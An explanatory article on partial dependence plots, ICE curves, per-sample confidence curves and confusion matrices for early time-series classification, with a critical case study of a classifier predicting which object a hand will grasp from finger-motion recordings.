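# Partial dependence plots, per-sample confidence curves and confusion matrices: what they show about the features a classifier relies on over time

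## The three displays and how each is computed

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to one of several classes. Most classifiers compute a probability for every class and choose the class with the highest one. A partial dependence (PD) plot shows how the average probability of a class changes with one input. A per-sample confidence curve follows the probabilities for a single case as more data about it arrive, and a confusion matrix counts how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. An analyst can draw all three without knowing how the classifier works, because they require only its inputs and outputs and, for the confusion matrix, the correct classes.

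### Naming an object before the hand arrives

Suppose a person wearing a sensor glove reaches for a cup on a table that also holds a bottle and a pen. The glove streams finger positions to a computer, where a classifier has to name the object before the hand reaches it. In *Hand Grasping Synergies As Biometrics*, subjects wore a glove of this kind, which recorded their finger joint angles 125 times a second while they rapidly grasped 25 everyday objects.

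One use for early prediction is in virtual reality. *Predicting User Grasp Intentions in Virtual Reality* (Zeng, 2025) describes a set-up in which a robotic arm moves a real prop to where the user is about to grasp a virtual object, so that the hand closes on something solid. The prediction has to come early to give the arm time to move. This is feasible because the fingers begin to take on the object's shape well before contact. *Predicting Object Size from Hand Kinematics* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2015) tracked wrist velocity and grip opening throughout reaches towards large and small objects, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at the peaks of these measures. It found that the movement measures developed in parallel but at different rates.

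Each reach is one case. A channel is a quantity that the sensors record at every time step, such as the distance between thumb and index finger, and a case with several channels is a multivariate time series. A feature is any single input to the classifier. It may be a channel or a summary of one, such as its average over the first 20 time steps. In *XMTC*, Sabbagh Gol, Valkov and Linsen (2025) fixed motion sensors to the hand and computed the line from the thumb to each of the other four fingers. The three spatial coordinates of each line gave them twelve channels. (XMTC is also the name of their software, which puts all three displays into one interface.) They trained their classifiers on 80% of the recordings, the training data, and held back the other 20% as test data to check the predictions against the known classes.

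Early classification means naming the class of a time series before the whole series has arrived. *Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem for a series of T time steps. At step t, the system has only the measurements x₁, …, xₜ and must either name a class or wait for another measurement. At step T, it must name a class. Wrong answers and delay each carry a penalty, and a good system keeps the sum of the two low on average. One stopping rule is to answer as soon as the highest class probability reaches a fixed threshold. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (Renault and Cornuéjols, 2026) describes this rule as competitive across many data sets despite its simplicity.

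The window length is the number of time steps, counted from the start of the series, that the classifier receives. Many classifiers need inputs of one fixed size, which makes a growing window awkward to handle. Renault and colleagues report that some researchers train a single classifier and convert every window into the same number of summary values, such as the mean and standard deviation so far. Others train a separate classifier for each window length, usually about twenty of them, one for every 5% of the series. Sabbagh Gol and colleagues used much smaller increments, training one classifier on the first 10 time steps, another on the first 20, and so on. The longest recording in one of their experiments had 1,436 steps, which means well over a hundred classifiers for a single task.

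In *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, Hossain and Gani (2026) predicted how meltwater lakes on the Greenland Ice Sheet would end the season (drain fast, drain slowly, freeze over or disappear under snow). They retrained their model at each of 14 cutoff dates instead of giving shorter inputs to one classifier trained on complete series. They argue that a full-year model given a short series has less evidence and also receives input unlike anything in its training data, and that these two effects cannot be separated afterwards. They gave one component of an existing full-season classifier data only up to 1 May, and it got 21.0% of the lakes right, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained for that date did 31.2 percentage points better.

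Separate models also have drawbacks. They don't share what they have learned, and any comparison between two window lengths also compares two different models.

### Partial dependence and ICE curves

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, proposed partial dependence as a way to picture a function with too many inputs to plot. Choose one feature and call its value v. Let c stand for all the other features of a case, and let fₖ(v, c) be the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The partial dependence of class k on the chosen feature is the average of fₖ over the distribution of the other features:

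PDₖ(v) = E[ fₖ(v, C) ]

Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so in practice the average runs over the n cases of a data set:

PDₖ(v) ≈ (1/n) · [ fₖ(v, c₁) + fₖ(v, c₂) + … + fₖ(v, cₙ) ]

As a procedure:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, for instance 50 evenly spaced values between the smallest and the largest in the data.
2. Write the first grid value into the chosen feature of every case, and leave all the other features alone.
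3. Run the classifier on the altered cases and average the probabilities of class k.
4. Do the same for the remaining grid values and join up the averages.

Every grid value requires a full pass through the data, so with 274 test cases, 12 features and 50 grid values per feature, a model has to make 164,400 predictions. Friedman gave a shortcut for decision trees that needs no pass through the data. Where the tree splits on a feature other than the one being plotted, the shortcut follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. According to *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the shortcut is the default for the tree models that support it, and its results can differ from those of the full calculation when features are correlated.

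An example small enough to do by hand has two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1: x₁ is the distance from thumb to index finger and x₂ the distance from thumb to little finger. Suppose that the classifier computes the probability of "cup" as

p = 0.2 + 0.5·x₁ + 0.2·x₂

and that the data set holds three reaches, with x₂ equal to 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Reach | x₂ | p when x₁ = 0 | p when x₁ = 0.5 | p when x₁ = 1 |
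|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Average (PD) | | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The bottom row is the PD curve. It rises from 0.3 to 0.8 with a slope of 0.5, the coefficient of x₁ in the formula. The curve does not depend on the three reaches' original x₁ values, which step 2 overwrites, or on their true classes. A classifier that is usually wrong can therefore have a PD curve as tidy as a good classifier's.

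The rows for A, B and C are individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one per case, and the PD curve is their mean. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) proposed plotting the individual curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. In the example the curves are parallel because x₂ raises or lowers the probability without changing the effect of x₁. Where features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another, the curves differ in shape, and the average can hide this. Goldstein and colleagues also recommend marking each case's actual feature value on its curve. The other points on the curve are predictions for altered cases, some of which may be unlike anything in the training data.

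With several classes, there is one PD curve for each. The class probabilities of every case add up to 1, so the PD curves also add up to 1 at each value of v. If "bottle" were the only alternative to "cup" in the example, its curve would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 and add no information to the curve for "cup". With eight classes this constraint is harder to notice, and a falling curve may only reflect a rise in other classes' curves. The vertical axis is worth checking because Friedman drew his multi-class curves on a logarithmic score instead of the probability, and on that scale the curves do not follow this sum rule.

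A more obvious way to take the average is to use only the cases where x₁ is actually near v, but Friedman pointed out a drawback. Suppose people open all their fingers together, so that every reach with x₁ = 0 also has x₂ = 0 and every reach with x₁ = 1 has x₂ = 1. The averages are then 0.2 and 0.9, a rise of 0.7, of which 0.2 comes from x₂. The PD curve still rises by 0.5, which is what x₁ contributes inside the model. However, computing the PD curve involves giving the classifier hand shapes that never occurred, such as the index finger against the thumb with the little finger spread wide.

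What the model does, what the data contain and what causes the outcome are separate questions. Molnar explains in the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* that the analyst intervenes on a feature and measures the change in the prediction, so the relationship is causal for the model, though not necessarily for the real world. In the grasping task, for example, spreading the fingers raises the classifier's probability of "cup", but in reality the choice of object shapes the hand.

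Both features in the example are single numbers, but a channel is a series of numbers. To compute a PD curve for a channel, an analyst must first decide what it means to set a series to a value.

### Confidence curves

A confidence curve belongs to one case. Take the recording of a single reach, cut it off after t time steps, give that piece to the model for window length t, and note the probability of every class. Then lengthen the window and repeat. In symbols, with f⁽ᵗ⁾ for the model trained on windows of length t:

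pₖ(t) = fₖ⁽ᵗ⁾(x₁, …, xₜ)

For a reach towards a cup the result might look like this.

| Window length | Bottle | Cup | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A system that answers as soon as any probability reaches 0.4 outputs "bottle" after 10 steps, which is wrong. With a threshold of 0.6 it answers correctly at step 30, and with 0.8 it gives the same answer at step 40. "Confidence" here means the size of the predicted probability. Calibration is whether cases given a probability of 0.85 turn out to be right 85% of the time, and it can't be determined from a single curve.

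Analysts plot these numbers either as one line per class or as a heatmap with a row for each class, a column for each window length and colour for the probability. Sabbagh Gol and colleagues used a heatmap that shows probabilities below 0.1 in grey, those from 0.1 to 0.5 in yellow and those above 0.5 in red. This makes strong predictions easy to see, but it exaggerates the difference between 0.49 and 0.51. With eight possible classes, a probability of 0.4 can also be the highest by a wide margin and still appear in yellow.

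When each window length has its own model, both the data and the model change from one column to the next. In the table, the probability of "cup" rises from 0.45 at step 20 to 0.65 at step 30. The ten extra time steps of finger movement may account for the rise, or the model for 30 steps may have learned something different about the first 20. The curve does not show which. With a single classifier for all window lengths, only the data change.

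The horizontal axis is also accurate only if the features at each date were computed without later measurements. Hossain and Gani list common steps that break this condition: filling a gap from the values on both sides of it, smoothing with a window centred on the current day, and attaching whole-season statistics to every day. They replaced all of these with versions that use only past data, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Benchmarks have the same problem. Renault and colleagues cite a count in which 71% of the field's reference data sets contain series already rescaled by the mean and standard deviation of the complete series, which aren't available when an early classifier makes its prediction.

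Confidence curves are easy to mix up with ICE curves, since both give one line per case with a probability on the vertical axis.

| | ICE curve | Confidence curve |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Value of one feature | Window length |
| What changes along the line | One feature, which the analyst sets | The amount of recorded data, and often the model |
| Inputs | Mostly altered cases | Recorded data only |

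Only the ICE curve varies a feature. When the probability of "cup" jumps at step 30, all twelve channels have grown longer at once, so the confidence curve doesn't show which one mattered.

### Confusion matrices

In scikit-learn's *confusion_matrix*, the entry in row i and column j is the number of cases of class i that the classifier put in class j. Suppose the model for 20 time steps gives these results on 30 test reaches.

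| True class | Predicted bottle | Predicted cup | Predicted pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Cup | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Pen | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The 22 correct predictions out of 30 lie on the diagonal, giving an accuracy of 73%. Nearly all the errors are between bottle and cup, which the accuracy figure does not show. Each row shows how many objects of one class the model recognised, and each column shows how often one of its predictions was correct. In the second row, the model recognised 6 of the 10 cups. In the first column, it predicted "bottle" 11 times and was correct 7 times (64%).

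Confusion matrices differ in which axis holds the true class. Sabbagh Gol and colleagues put it in the rows, but *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) shows a matrix with the true class on the horizontal axis and the prediction on the vertical one. A reader who misses the difference will think bottles were mistaken for cups when cups were mistaken for bottles.

To fill in the confusion matrix, the analyst keeps only the most probable class for each case and discards the probabilities. A reach that scores 0.45 for cup and 0.43 for bottle therefore counts as much as one that scores 0.95 for cup. Each matrix describes one model at one window length, and a series of matrices, one per window length, shows roughly how the confusions decrease as the hand moves.

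### Two meanings of "over time"

During a reach, which lasts a second or two, more and more of one series becomes visible. A glove system may also stay in use for months, while new people wear it, sensors age and somebody retrains the model. These two kinds of change over time are largely unrelated. Renault and Cornuéjols use t for the time steps inside one series and u for the successive series the system receives in use. From one u to another, the inputs may shift (smaller hands, for example), or the relation between inputs and classes may change, which they call concept drift.

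Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iPDP*, adapted the PD curve to the slower kind of change. In their setting the model receives a small update after every new case, and recomputing a full PD curve each time would be too expensive. They keep a running average instead:

new PD curve = (1 − α) · old PD curve + α · ICE curve of the newest case

The grid of feature values is updated in the same way, so the curve covers the feature's new range when its values shift. On an artificial data stream, the curve for a person's salary was flat until the rule that defined the classes began to depend on salary. It later shifted sideways when the salaries themselves changed. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast older cases lose weight. At α = 0.1, a case from ten updates ago still has about a third of the weight of the newest (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and its ICE curve came from the model at that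 time. The averaged curve therefore blends many successive models and lags behind the current one.

Only the confidence curve has a time axis, which shows time within a single series. To show change over time with PD plots or confusion matrices, an analyst has to set several side by side, one for each model variant. Model variants are classifiers trained for the same task that differ in window length, training date, algorithm, settings or random seed. Two PD plots labelled "early" and "late" could therefore refer to windows of 20 and 40 time steps or to models trained in March and September.

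### From a confusion to a feature

In practice, engineers use the displays one after another, and Sabbagh Gol and colleagues designed their software around such a sequence. To see which classes the glove system confuses, an engineer starts with the confusion matrix and finds four cups among the predicted bottles. To see when the system decides such a case, she draws the confidence curve for one of the four, which might show "cup" overtaking "bottle" at step 30 and staying ahead. She then draws the PD curves of "cup" and "bottle" from the same model to find which feature moves the probability, looking for one on which one curve rises while the other falls.

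The last step is less rigorous than the others. The PD curve averages over all the reaches in the data set, including those for pens, so a feature that separates cups from bottles on average may not be the one that decided the prediction for this reach. The ICE curves for this reach are better evidence, but they still describe one model at one window length, while the confidence curve covers four.

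## A case study: predicting which object a hand will grasp

Sabbagh Gol and colleagues used all three displays on recordings of 29 adults reaching for objects. They released their full account as a preprint in February 2025 and presented a shorter, peer-reviewed version at a visualisation conference in Erlangen later that year.

### The recordings

Each reach went from a fixed starting position to an object 30 cm to the participant's left or right. Touch sensors registered when the hand left the start and when it reached the object. The participants completed each of the three experiments twice.

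| | Objects | What participants did | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Real bottle, cup, knife and pen | Grasp the object, then move it or use it in one of two ways, such as pouring or drinking | 1,370 |
| Experiment 2 | 3D-printed bar, box, dice and plank | Grasp, touch or push the object | 1,388 |
| Experiment 3 | The same printed objects | Grasp the object, then place it precisely, put it down anywhere, hold it or throw it away | 1,834 |

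The classifier had to predict the object and its side, but not the action. This gives eight classes, such as l_cup (a cup on the left) and r_pen (a pen on the right). Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, or 25% if the side were already known.

The tracking system took 960 samples a second, so a window of 10 time steps lasts about a hundredth of a second and one of 380 steps lasts 0.4 seconds. Most reaches in Experiment 1 lasted 600 to 800 steps.

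The twelve thumb-to-finger channels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The x axis points upwards, the y axis forwards and the z axis from right to left. The channel names combine finger and axis, so "tmax" is the x component of the thumb-middle aperture, not a maximum. *Grasp Prediction based on Local Finger Motion Dynamics* (Valkov, Kockwelp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of tracker and similar finger measurements. It explains that these measurements suit the task because the gap between thumb and index finger ends up slightly wider than the object, whether the hand is large or small. It also notes that its measurements leave out the hand's position but retain its orientation. The same seems true of the twelve channels, since their x, y and z components all change if a person tilts the wrist without moving the fingers.

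Short reaches end before a long window is full, so the authors stretched those series to the required length for training. In Experiment 1, every reach was still under way at step 380. By step 1,436 even the longest had finished, so the last model's accuracy measures how well it recognises complete reaches rather than how well it predicts the object during a reach.

### DrCIF, a forest built on random intervals

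The case study began with HIVE-COTE 2.0, a combination of four time series classifiers that Middlehurst, Large and colleagues proposed in *HIVE-COTE 2.0* (2021). The first classifier searches for short characteristic shapes anywhere in a series, the second counts recurring patterns, and the third applies thousands of random filters. The fourth, DrCIF (Diverse Representation Canonical Interval Forest), summarises what happens in particular stretches of time. HIVE-COTE 2.0 takes a weighted average of their class probabilities, where each classifier's weight is its estimated accuracy raised to the fourth power. An estimated accuracy of 90% therefore gives a weight of 0.66, and 80% gives 0.41.

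DrCIF received the highest weight at all window lengths. Sabbagh Gol and colleagues then dropped the other three classifiers and report that accuracy on their data did not fall. DrCIF alone also needs much less computing than the full ensemble. On 112 benchmark data sets, Middlehurst and colleagues needed 340 hours to train HIVE-COTE 2.0 and 45 hours to train DrCIF, with peak memory of 6.7 and 0.9 gigabytes respectively.

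On other data, the shortcut might reduce accuracy. Middlehurst and colleagues found the full combination significantly more accurate on average than any version with fewer parts, and more accurate than picking whichever part had the best estimated accuracy. *RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) lists average accuracies of 90.0% for HIVE-COTE 2.0 and 88.3% for DrCIF on 90 single-channel data sets. The paper's own method feeds the output of random filters to a model pretrained on synthetic tables. It matches HIVE-COTE 2.0 on these benchmarks without training on the data set in question, and takes a median of 30 seconds per run.

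DrCIF builds each of its decision trees as follows:

1. Make three versions of every series: the recorded values, the changes from one step to the next, and the periodogram, which gives the strength of the oscillation at each frequency.
2. Choose random intervals in each version, taking each interval from one randomly chosen channel.
3. Choose 10 of 29 summary measures at random. Seven of them are simple ones such as the mean, the slope and the minimum, and the other 22 come from a standard collection for time series called catch22.
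4. Compute the 10 measures on every interval, and train a decision tree on the results.

A window of 380 steps with 12 channels yields 71 intervals under Middlehurst and colleagues' formula, so each tree has about 710 numbers to choose from. Sabbagh Gol and colleagues trained 200 trees per window (Middlehurst and colleagues had used 500) and took a majority vote, so a confidence of 0.6 can be read roughly as 120 trees agreeing.

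A tree might split on the slope of tmax between steps 100 and 160, but the PD plots in XMTC are coarser. Each channel has one panel, with the channel's range of values on the horizontal axis, so an analyst cannot tell from the PD curve for tmax whether the forest relies on the channel's level, slope or oscillation, or at which moment in the reach. The paper does not explain how the software sets a whole channel to one value.

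### Experiment 1: accuracy and confusions

An analyst using XMTC starts with a plot of test accuracy against window length and a histogram of reach durations. On the 274 randomly chosen test reaches of Experiment 1, accuracy was 35.4% after 10 steps, 61.3% after 200, 71.9% after 380 and 85.4% at the end.

The preprint recommends the 380-step model because it predicts the object before any participant has touched one. (The preprint says that all series are "shorter" than this window, but it must mean longer.) In a reach of typical length, a prediction at step 380 leaves 0.2 to 0.4 seconds before contact. Whether that is enough depends on what the system has to do in that time.

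Hovering over a point on the accuracy plot opens the confusion matrix for that model. After 10 steps the model could mainly tell left from right. After 200 steps most of the remaining errors were between similar objects on the same side, bottles with cups and knives with pens. The number of correct predictions in each class developed like this:

| Class | Test reaches | 10 steps | 200 steps | 380 steps | 1,436 steps |
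|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_bottle | 34 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 32 |
| l_cup | 34 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 25 |
| l_knife | 34 | 13 | 23 | 24 | 29 |
| l_pen | 34 | 13 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| r_bottle | 35 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 27 |
| r_cup | 35 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 27 |
| r_knife | 34 | 15 | 28 | 29 | 32 |
| r_pen | 34 | 13 | 27 | 29 | 28 |

The preprint gives 24 test reaches for l_cup but counts 25 correct predictions for the last model. The number of reaches is probably 34, which fits both the percentages in that row and the total of 274.

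Adding up the rows for each pair shows that after 200 steps the model had identified 79% of the knives and pens but only 43% of the bottles and cups. By the end, it had identified 90% and 80%. This breakdown is more useful to a designer than the overall accuracy of 61.3%, because a system that only had to distinguish a pen from a cup could probably answer much earlier.

The authors describe l_cup inconsistently, writing first that it improves almost as fast as l_pen and later that it is the hardest class. The table shows that l_cup is clearly one of the hard classes, with 41% correct after 200 steps and the lowest accuracy of any class at both 380 and 1,436 steps.

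After a hundredth of a second of movement, the forest reached 35.4% accuracy, well above the 25% available from knowing the side. Ansuini and colleagues found independent evidence that hand shape differs between objects this early. They had 15 people reach for a grapefruit or a hazelnut, and the gap between thumb and index finger was already wider for the grapefruit in the first tenth of the movement. However, participants reached for the same object ten times in a row, so they could have prepared their hands. The result makes it plausible that a classifier could use finger spacing from the start, but it is not evidence that this forest did.

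### Experiment 1: single reaches and PD curves

The study includes confidence heatmaps for two individual reaches towards the pen on the left (l_pen), which the researchers considered the easiest class. For one reach, every model with a window longer than 60 steps gave l_pen a probability above 0.6. For the other, the probability stayed above 0.5 from step 160 and exceeded 0.95 at some window lengths.

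For one of two reaches towards the cup on the left, the models predicted l_bottle until step 890 and then correctly predicted l_cup. For the other, no class ever received a high probability. The prediction began as l_bottle, changed briefly to l_cup, then returned to l_bottle and was still l_bottle at step 680.

The late correction at step 890 may not reflect any new movement of the hand. Most reaches in this experiment were over by step 800. If this one was too, the correction came from switching to a different model or from stretching the series to a different length. In that case, an engineer would be wrong to read the heatmap as "the hand becomes recognisable at step 890".

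In the last step, PD plots compare r_cup with a second class, but the paper is unclear about which. It introduces the pair as r_cup and r_knife, "the most challenging classes", and the figure caption names the same two, but the description of the curves has r_cup falling while r_bottle rises. This matters because cups and bottles are hard to tell apart, whereas r_knife was one of the easiest classes, with 32 of 34 reaches correct at the end. If the figure shows r_knife, it explains how the model separates two objects that it rarely confuses.

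Whichever pair of classes was plotted, the curves for the y components of the thumb-index, thumb-middle and thumb-ring lines looked alike for both classes, while the curves for the x components of the thumb-middle, thumb-ring and thumb-little lines differed. The paper concludes from this that the x channels could improve classification accuracy. But the forest already had the x channels, and a PD curve only describes how its output responds to them. Measuring how much they contribute to accuracy would require retraining the forest without them, or scrambling their values and testing again.

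It is also unclear what physical difference these channels reflect. The x axis points upwards, so they record how much higher or lower a fingertip is than the thumb. People may spread their fingers differently for the two objects or tilt the whole hand differently, and either would change the x components. The difference matters when choosing sensors, because a single sensor on the back of the hand can measure tilt.

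### Experiment 2: a plateau at 60%

For the printed objects that participants grasped, touched or pushed, accuracy rose from 22.3% after 10 steps to 59.7% after 630, then stayed at about 60%, although the longest series ran to 2,842 steps. The authors showed this result to the expert who had collected the data, who pointed out that participants had been told to grasp, touch or push without paying attention to the type of object. The authors accepted this explanation and did not analyse the experiment further.

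This explanation is reasonable, because people can push a box and a bar with much the same hand shape. The recordings would then lack the information the classifier needs, and a better model would not help. The authors could have checked this with the displays they had built, by drawing separate confusion matrices for the grasps and for the touches and pushes. In Experiment 3, which used the same objects but only grasps, accuracy reached 93.2%. If the classifier did equally well on the grasps in Experiment 2, and they made up a third of the series, its accuracy on the touches and pushes would have to average about 43% to produce the overall 60%. Much lower accuracy on the grasps would point to another cause, such as a problem with the recordings.

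The accuracy plot was still useful because it showed the authors that something was wrong before they spent time interpreting PD curves from a model that misclassified two cases in five.

### Experiment 3: what changed for the dice

In the third experiment, the longest series had 1,378 steps, and no hand had reached its object by step 360. The authors suggest using the 360-step model when an early answer matters most and the 640-step model when accuracy matters most, since accuracy hardly rises after 640 steps. They looked most closely at l_dice, the small cube on the left.

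| Window length | Accuracy, all classes | l_dice correct (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0% | 11 |
| 360 | 73.0% | 34 |
| 640 | 91.0% | 46 |
| 1,378 | 93.2% | 46 |

Accuracy on other classes improved less steadily. For the box on the left, the number of correct predictions rose from 24 at step 360 to 43 at step 640, then fell to 40 by the end. A score of 46 out of 46 also doesn't prove that the model is always right, since a model that is right 95% of the time would get this score about once in ten attempts.

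Heatmaps for two randomly chosen l_dice reaches show correct predictions with a probability above 0.6 from steps 250 and 350. The authors regard these as further support for their findings, but the heatmaps add little because the 360-step model predicted 34 of the 46 reaches correctly. At that rate, its predictions for two randomly chosen reaches would both be correct more than half the time.

The authors then compared the PD curves for l_dice at 360 and 1,378 steps to find out why the score for that class had risen from 74% to 100%. The curves for tiax and tlax (the height differences between thumb and index finger and between thumb and little finger) were very similar in the two models, but those for tmax and trax, which involve the middle and ring fingers, had changed noticeably. The authors infer that tmax and trax "play a critical role" in the improvement.

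That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy for l_dice had already reached 100% at step 640, and the paper shows no PD curves for that model. Any change in the curves between 640 and 1,378 steps came after the improvement and cannot have caused it. The two models are also separately trained forests, and retraining even at the same window length would change their curves somewhat. An unchanged curve also does not rule out a channel as the source of the improvement. The range of index-finger heights at which the forest favours the dice could stay the same while more reaches fall inside it as the hand closes. Accuracy would then rise because of tiax without any change in its PD curve.

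### Testing on people the classifier has never seen

After seeing the results, a specialist in human-computer interaction asked how well the system would work for new users. To find out, the researchers went back to Experiment 1, trained on all participants except one, and tested on the person left out. Repeating this for each of the 29 participants at every window length meant training about 4,200 forests.

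At window 380, average accuracy was 60.6%, with a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points between participants. The random split had given 71.9%. (The preprint has 71.09%, but 197 correct out of 274 is 71.9%.) Average accuracy did not stay above 70% until after step 520, which is too late to guarantee a prediction before contact.

The random split is easier because it puts the same people in the training and test data. Each participant went through the experiment twice, so for roughly four in five test reaches, the training data include another reach by the same person for the same object, on the same side and with the same action. Leaving out one person in 29 removes much less training data than the 20% that the random split sets aside, so a shortage of training data cannot explain the lower accuracy on people left out of training. Both figures are valid, but 71.9% applies when the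 system has already recorded its user, and 60.6% when the user is new.

Some of the spread in accuracy between participants is due to chance. Each person contributed only about 47 reaches, so accuracies would vary by about 7 percentage points even if everyone were equally predictable. However, one participant, user22, was unusually hard to predict, and the authors call this person an outlier. They tested how well a model trained on the other 28 people predicted user22. They describe the result as a drop in performance when user22 was removed from the training data, which makes it sound as if those recordings were especially valuable for training, but the test didn't measure that.

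Other grasping studies found the same kind of drop. In Valkov and colleagues' study of 16 people, predictions of an object's size remained accurate for new people, but predictions of the object itself were "barely usable" for most of them. Different people had grasped the same object in different ways. After a brief recalibration with 150 short snippets of the new user's movements, accuracy rose above 87% for everyday objects. Zeng's model, whose features included thumb-to-fingertip lines, identified 96% of objects correctly in ordinary cross-validation but only 51% for unseen users. The data set included only six people, so a model had little chance to learn what different hands have in common. Zeng also plotted the recordings by similarity and found that they grouped more clearly by person than by task.

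The confusion matrices, heatmaps and PD curves in the XMTC study all come from models trained and tested on the same people, so the PD curves may partly reflect the habits of these 29 participants. The study does not include these displays for the models tested on people who were not in the training data. It therefore remains open whether bottles and cups are still the main problem for those models, and whether the x channels still separate them.

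### From a hypothesis to a finding

The study shows that an analyst can get from an accuracy curve to a specific, testable hypothesis in a few steps. One example is that the height of the middle and ring fingers relative to the thumb indicates that the hand will grasp a small cube. A single case cannot show how often such hypotheses are right.

To test this one, the researchers could have begun by training each model several times. DrCIF chooses its intervals, channels and measures at random, so a different random seed produces a different forest with somewhat different PD curves. The researchers report one forest per window length for the displays, and their PD plots have no uncertainty bands, so a reader cannot judge whether the change in tmax is larger than what a new seed would produce. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was with HIVE-COTE 2.0, since the researchers trained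 thousands of forests for the test on unseen users.

They could also have retrained the classifier without tmax and trax. A large fall in accuracy for l_dice would support their inference, but a small fall would be ambiguous, because the fingers move together and the index and little fingers may carry much of the same information. Nobody knows which finger distances distinguish the objects in these recordings, so the PD curves can't be compared with a correct answer, as they could be with artificial data generated by a known rule.

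The authors did not run a user study either. The expert who had carried out the recordings helped decide what the software should do and later found it suitable for the analysis. He could explain the plateau in Experiment 2 because he remembered the instructions, but nothing on the screen explained it. An analyst without that knowledge might well have blamed the classifier for the flat curve.

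## What the partial dependence formula can and cannot reveal

The grasping study had no correct answer to compare its PD curves with. If we replace the classifier with a short formula, we know exactly how the output depends on each feature, and a little algebra shows whether the PD curve matches.

### Additive models

A model is additive in a feature if its output is the sum of one function of that feature and another function of everything else, f(v, c) = g(v) + h(c). Averaging over the cases gives

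PD(v) = g(v) + average of h(c)

The average of h is the same number at every v, so the PD curve is g shifted up or down. This is why the curve in the glove example rose by 0.5, the coefficient of x₁. The result holds however strongly the features are correlated. Zhao and Hastie (2019) similarly show in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that if f(v, c) = g(v)·h(c), the PD curve is g multiplied by a constant.

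Because of the shift, the height of a PD curve depends on the other features as well as the one plotted. If a curve runs from 0.3 to 0.8, the rise of 0.5 comes from the plotted feature, but the starting level of 0.3 combines its contribution with those of all the others. A PD curve also doesn't show whether the model is additive. Goldstein and colleagues point out that this requires ICE curves, which are parallel for an additive model.

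### Several classes and two scales

Because the partial dependence curves of all classes add up to 1 at every value, one class's curve can fall even though the model never uses the feature to score that class.

Many classifiers compute a score for each class, raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total to get probabilities. Suppose the score for "cup" is 1.39·x₁ and the scores for "bottle" and "pen" are always 0. At x₁ = 0, each class has a probability of 0.33. At x₁ = 1, "cup" has 0.67 and the other two have 0.17 each. The curve for "pen" falls by half, but so does the curve for "bottle", so small values of x₁ indicate the two equally. An engineer who looked only at the "pen" curve could miss this. To find out whether x₁ separates two particular classes, she can plot the ratio of their probabilities, which stays at 1 for "pen" and "bottle".

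Probability and log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are both common vertical axes, and whether a model has interactions can depend on which is used. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.88 has log-odds of about 2. Suppose a model computes log-odds of 2·x₁ + 4·x₂. For a case with x₂ = 0, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. For a case with x₂ = 1, the same move raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998, because the probability is already close to 1. The two ICE curves look like an interaction on the probability scale but are parallel on the log-odds scale, where both rise by 2.

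The scale also affects the average. At x₁ = 0, the two cases have a mean probability of 0.74, but their mean log-odds is 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88. An analyst who wants a PD curve in log-odds has to convert every prediction before averaging, because converting the finished probability curve gives a different result.

Probabilities are better for a system that answers once a probability crosses a threshold, because the curve is then in the same units as the threshold. Log-odds are better for studying how a model combines its features, but in a forest, a class that receives no votes has a probability of 0 and therefore no finite log-odds.

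### Interactions and flat curves

One example is a model with two features that can each be 0 or 1. It gives a probability of 0.9 when they agree and 0.1 when they differ, and the data contain all four combinations equally often.

| Cases with | p when x₁ = 0 | p when x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average (PD) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The PD curve is flat at 0.5, yet changing x₁ moves the prediction for every case by 0.8. The curve for x₂ is also flat, so someone looking only at the two PD plots would conclude that the model ignores both inputs. The ICE curves (the upper two rows) cross, which reveals the dependence. A PD plot that sets both features together also reveals it, because it has a separate value for each of the four combinations.

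*How Much Can We See?* (Szepannek, 2019) presents a framework for measuring how much of a model's predictions a PD plot accounts for. In this example the plot accounts for none of them, because it gives 0.5 for every case and the model never outputs 0.5.

The flatness also depends on the data. If x₂ were 1 in 80% of the cases, the PD curve for x₁ would rise from 0.26 to 0.74 without any change in the model. PD plots of the same classifier can therefore differ between recordings from two groups of people because the groups differ.

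Goldstein and colleagues found a flat PD curve of this kind for treatment in data from a depression trial. They trained a model on 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, using the treatment and 37 other facts about each patient as features. The ICE curves rose for some patients and fell for others. Switching the treatment changed the predicted score on a standard depression scale by anything from −3 to +3 points, a clinically meaningful range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

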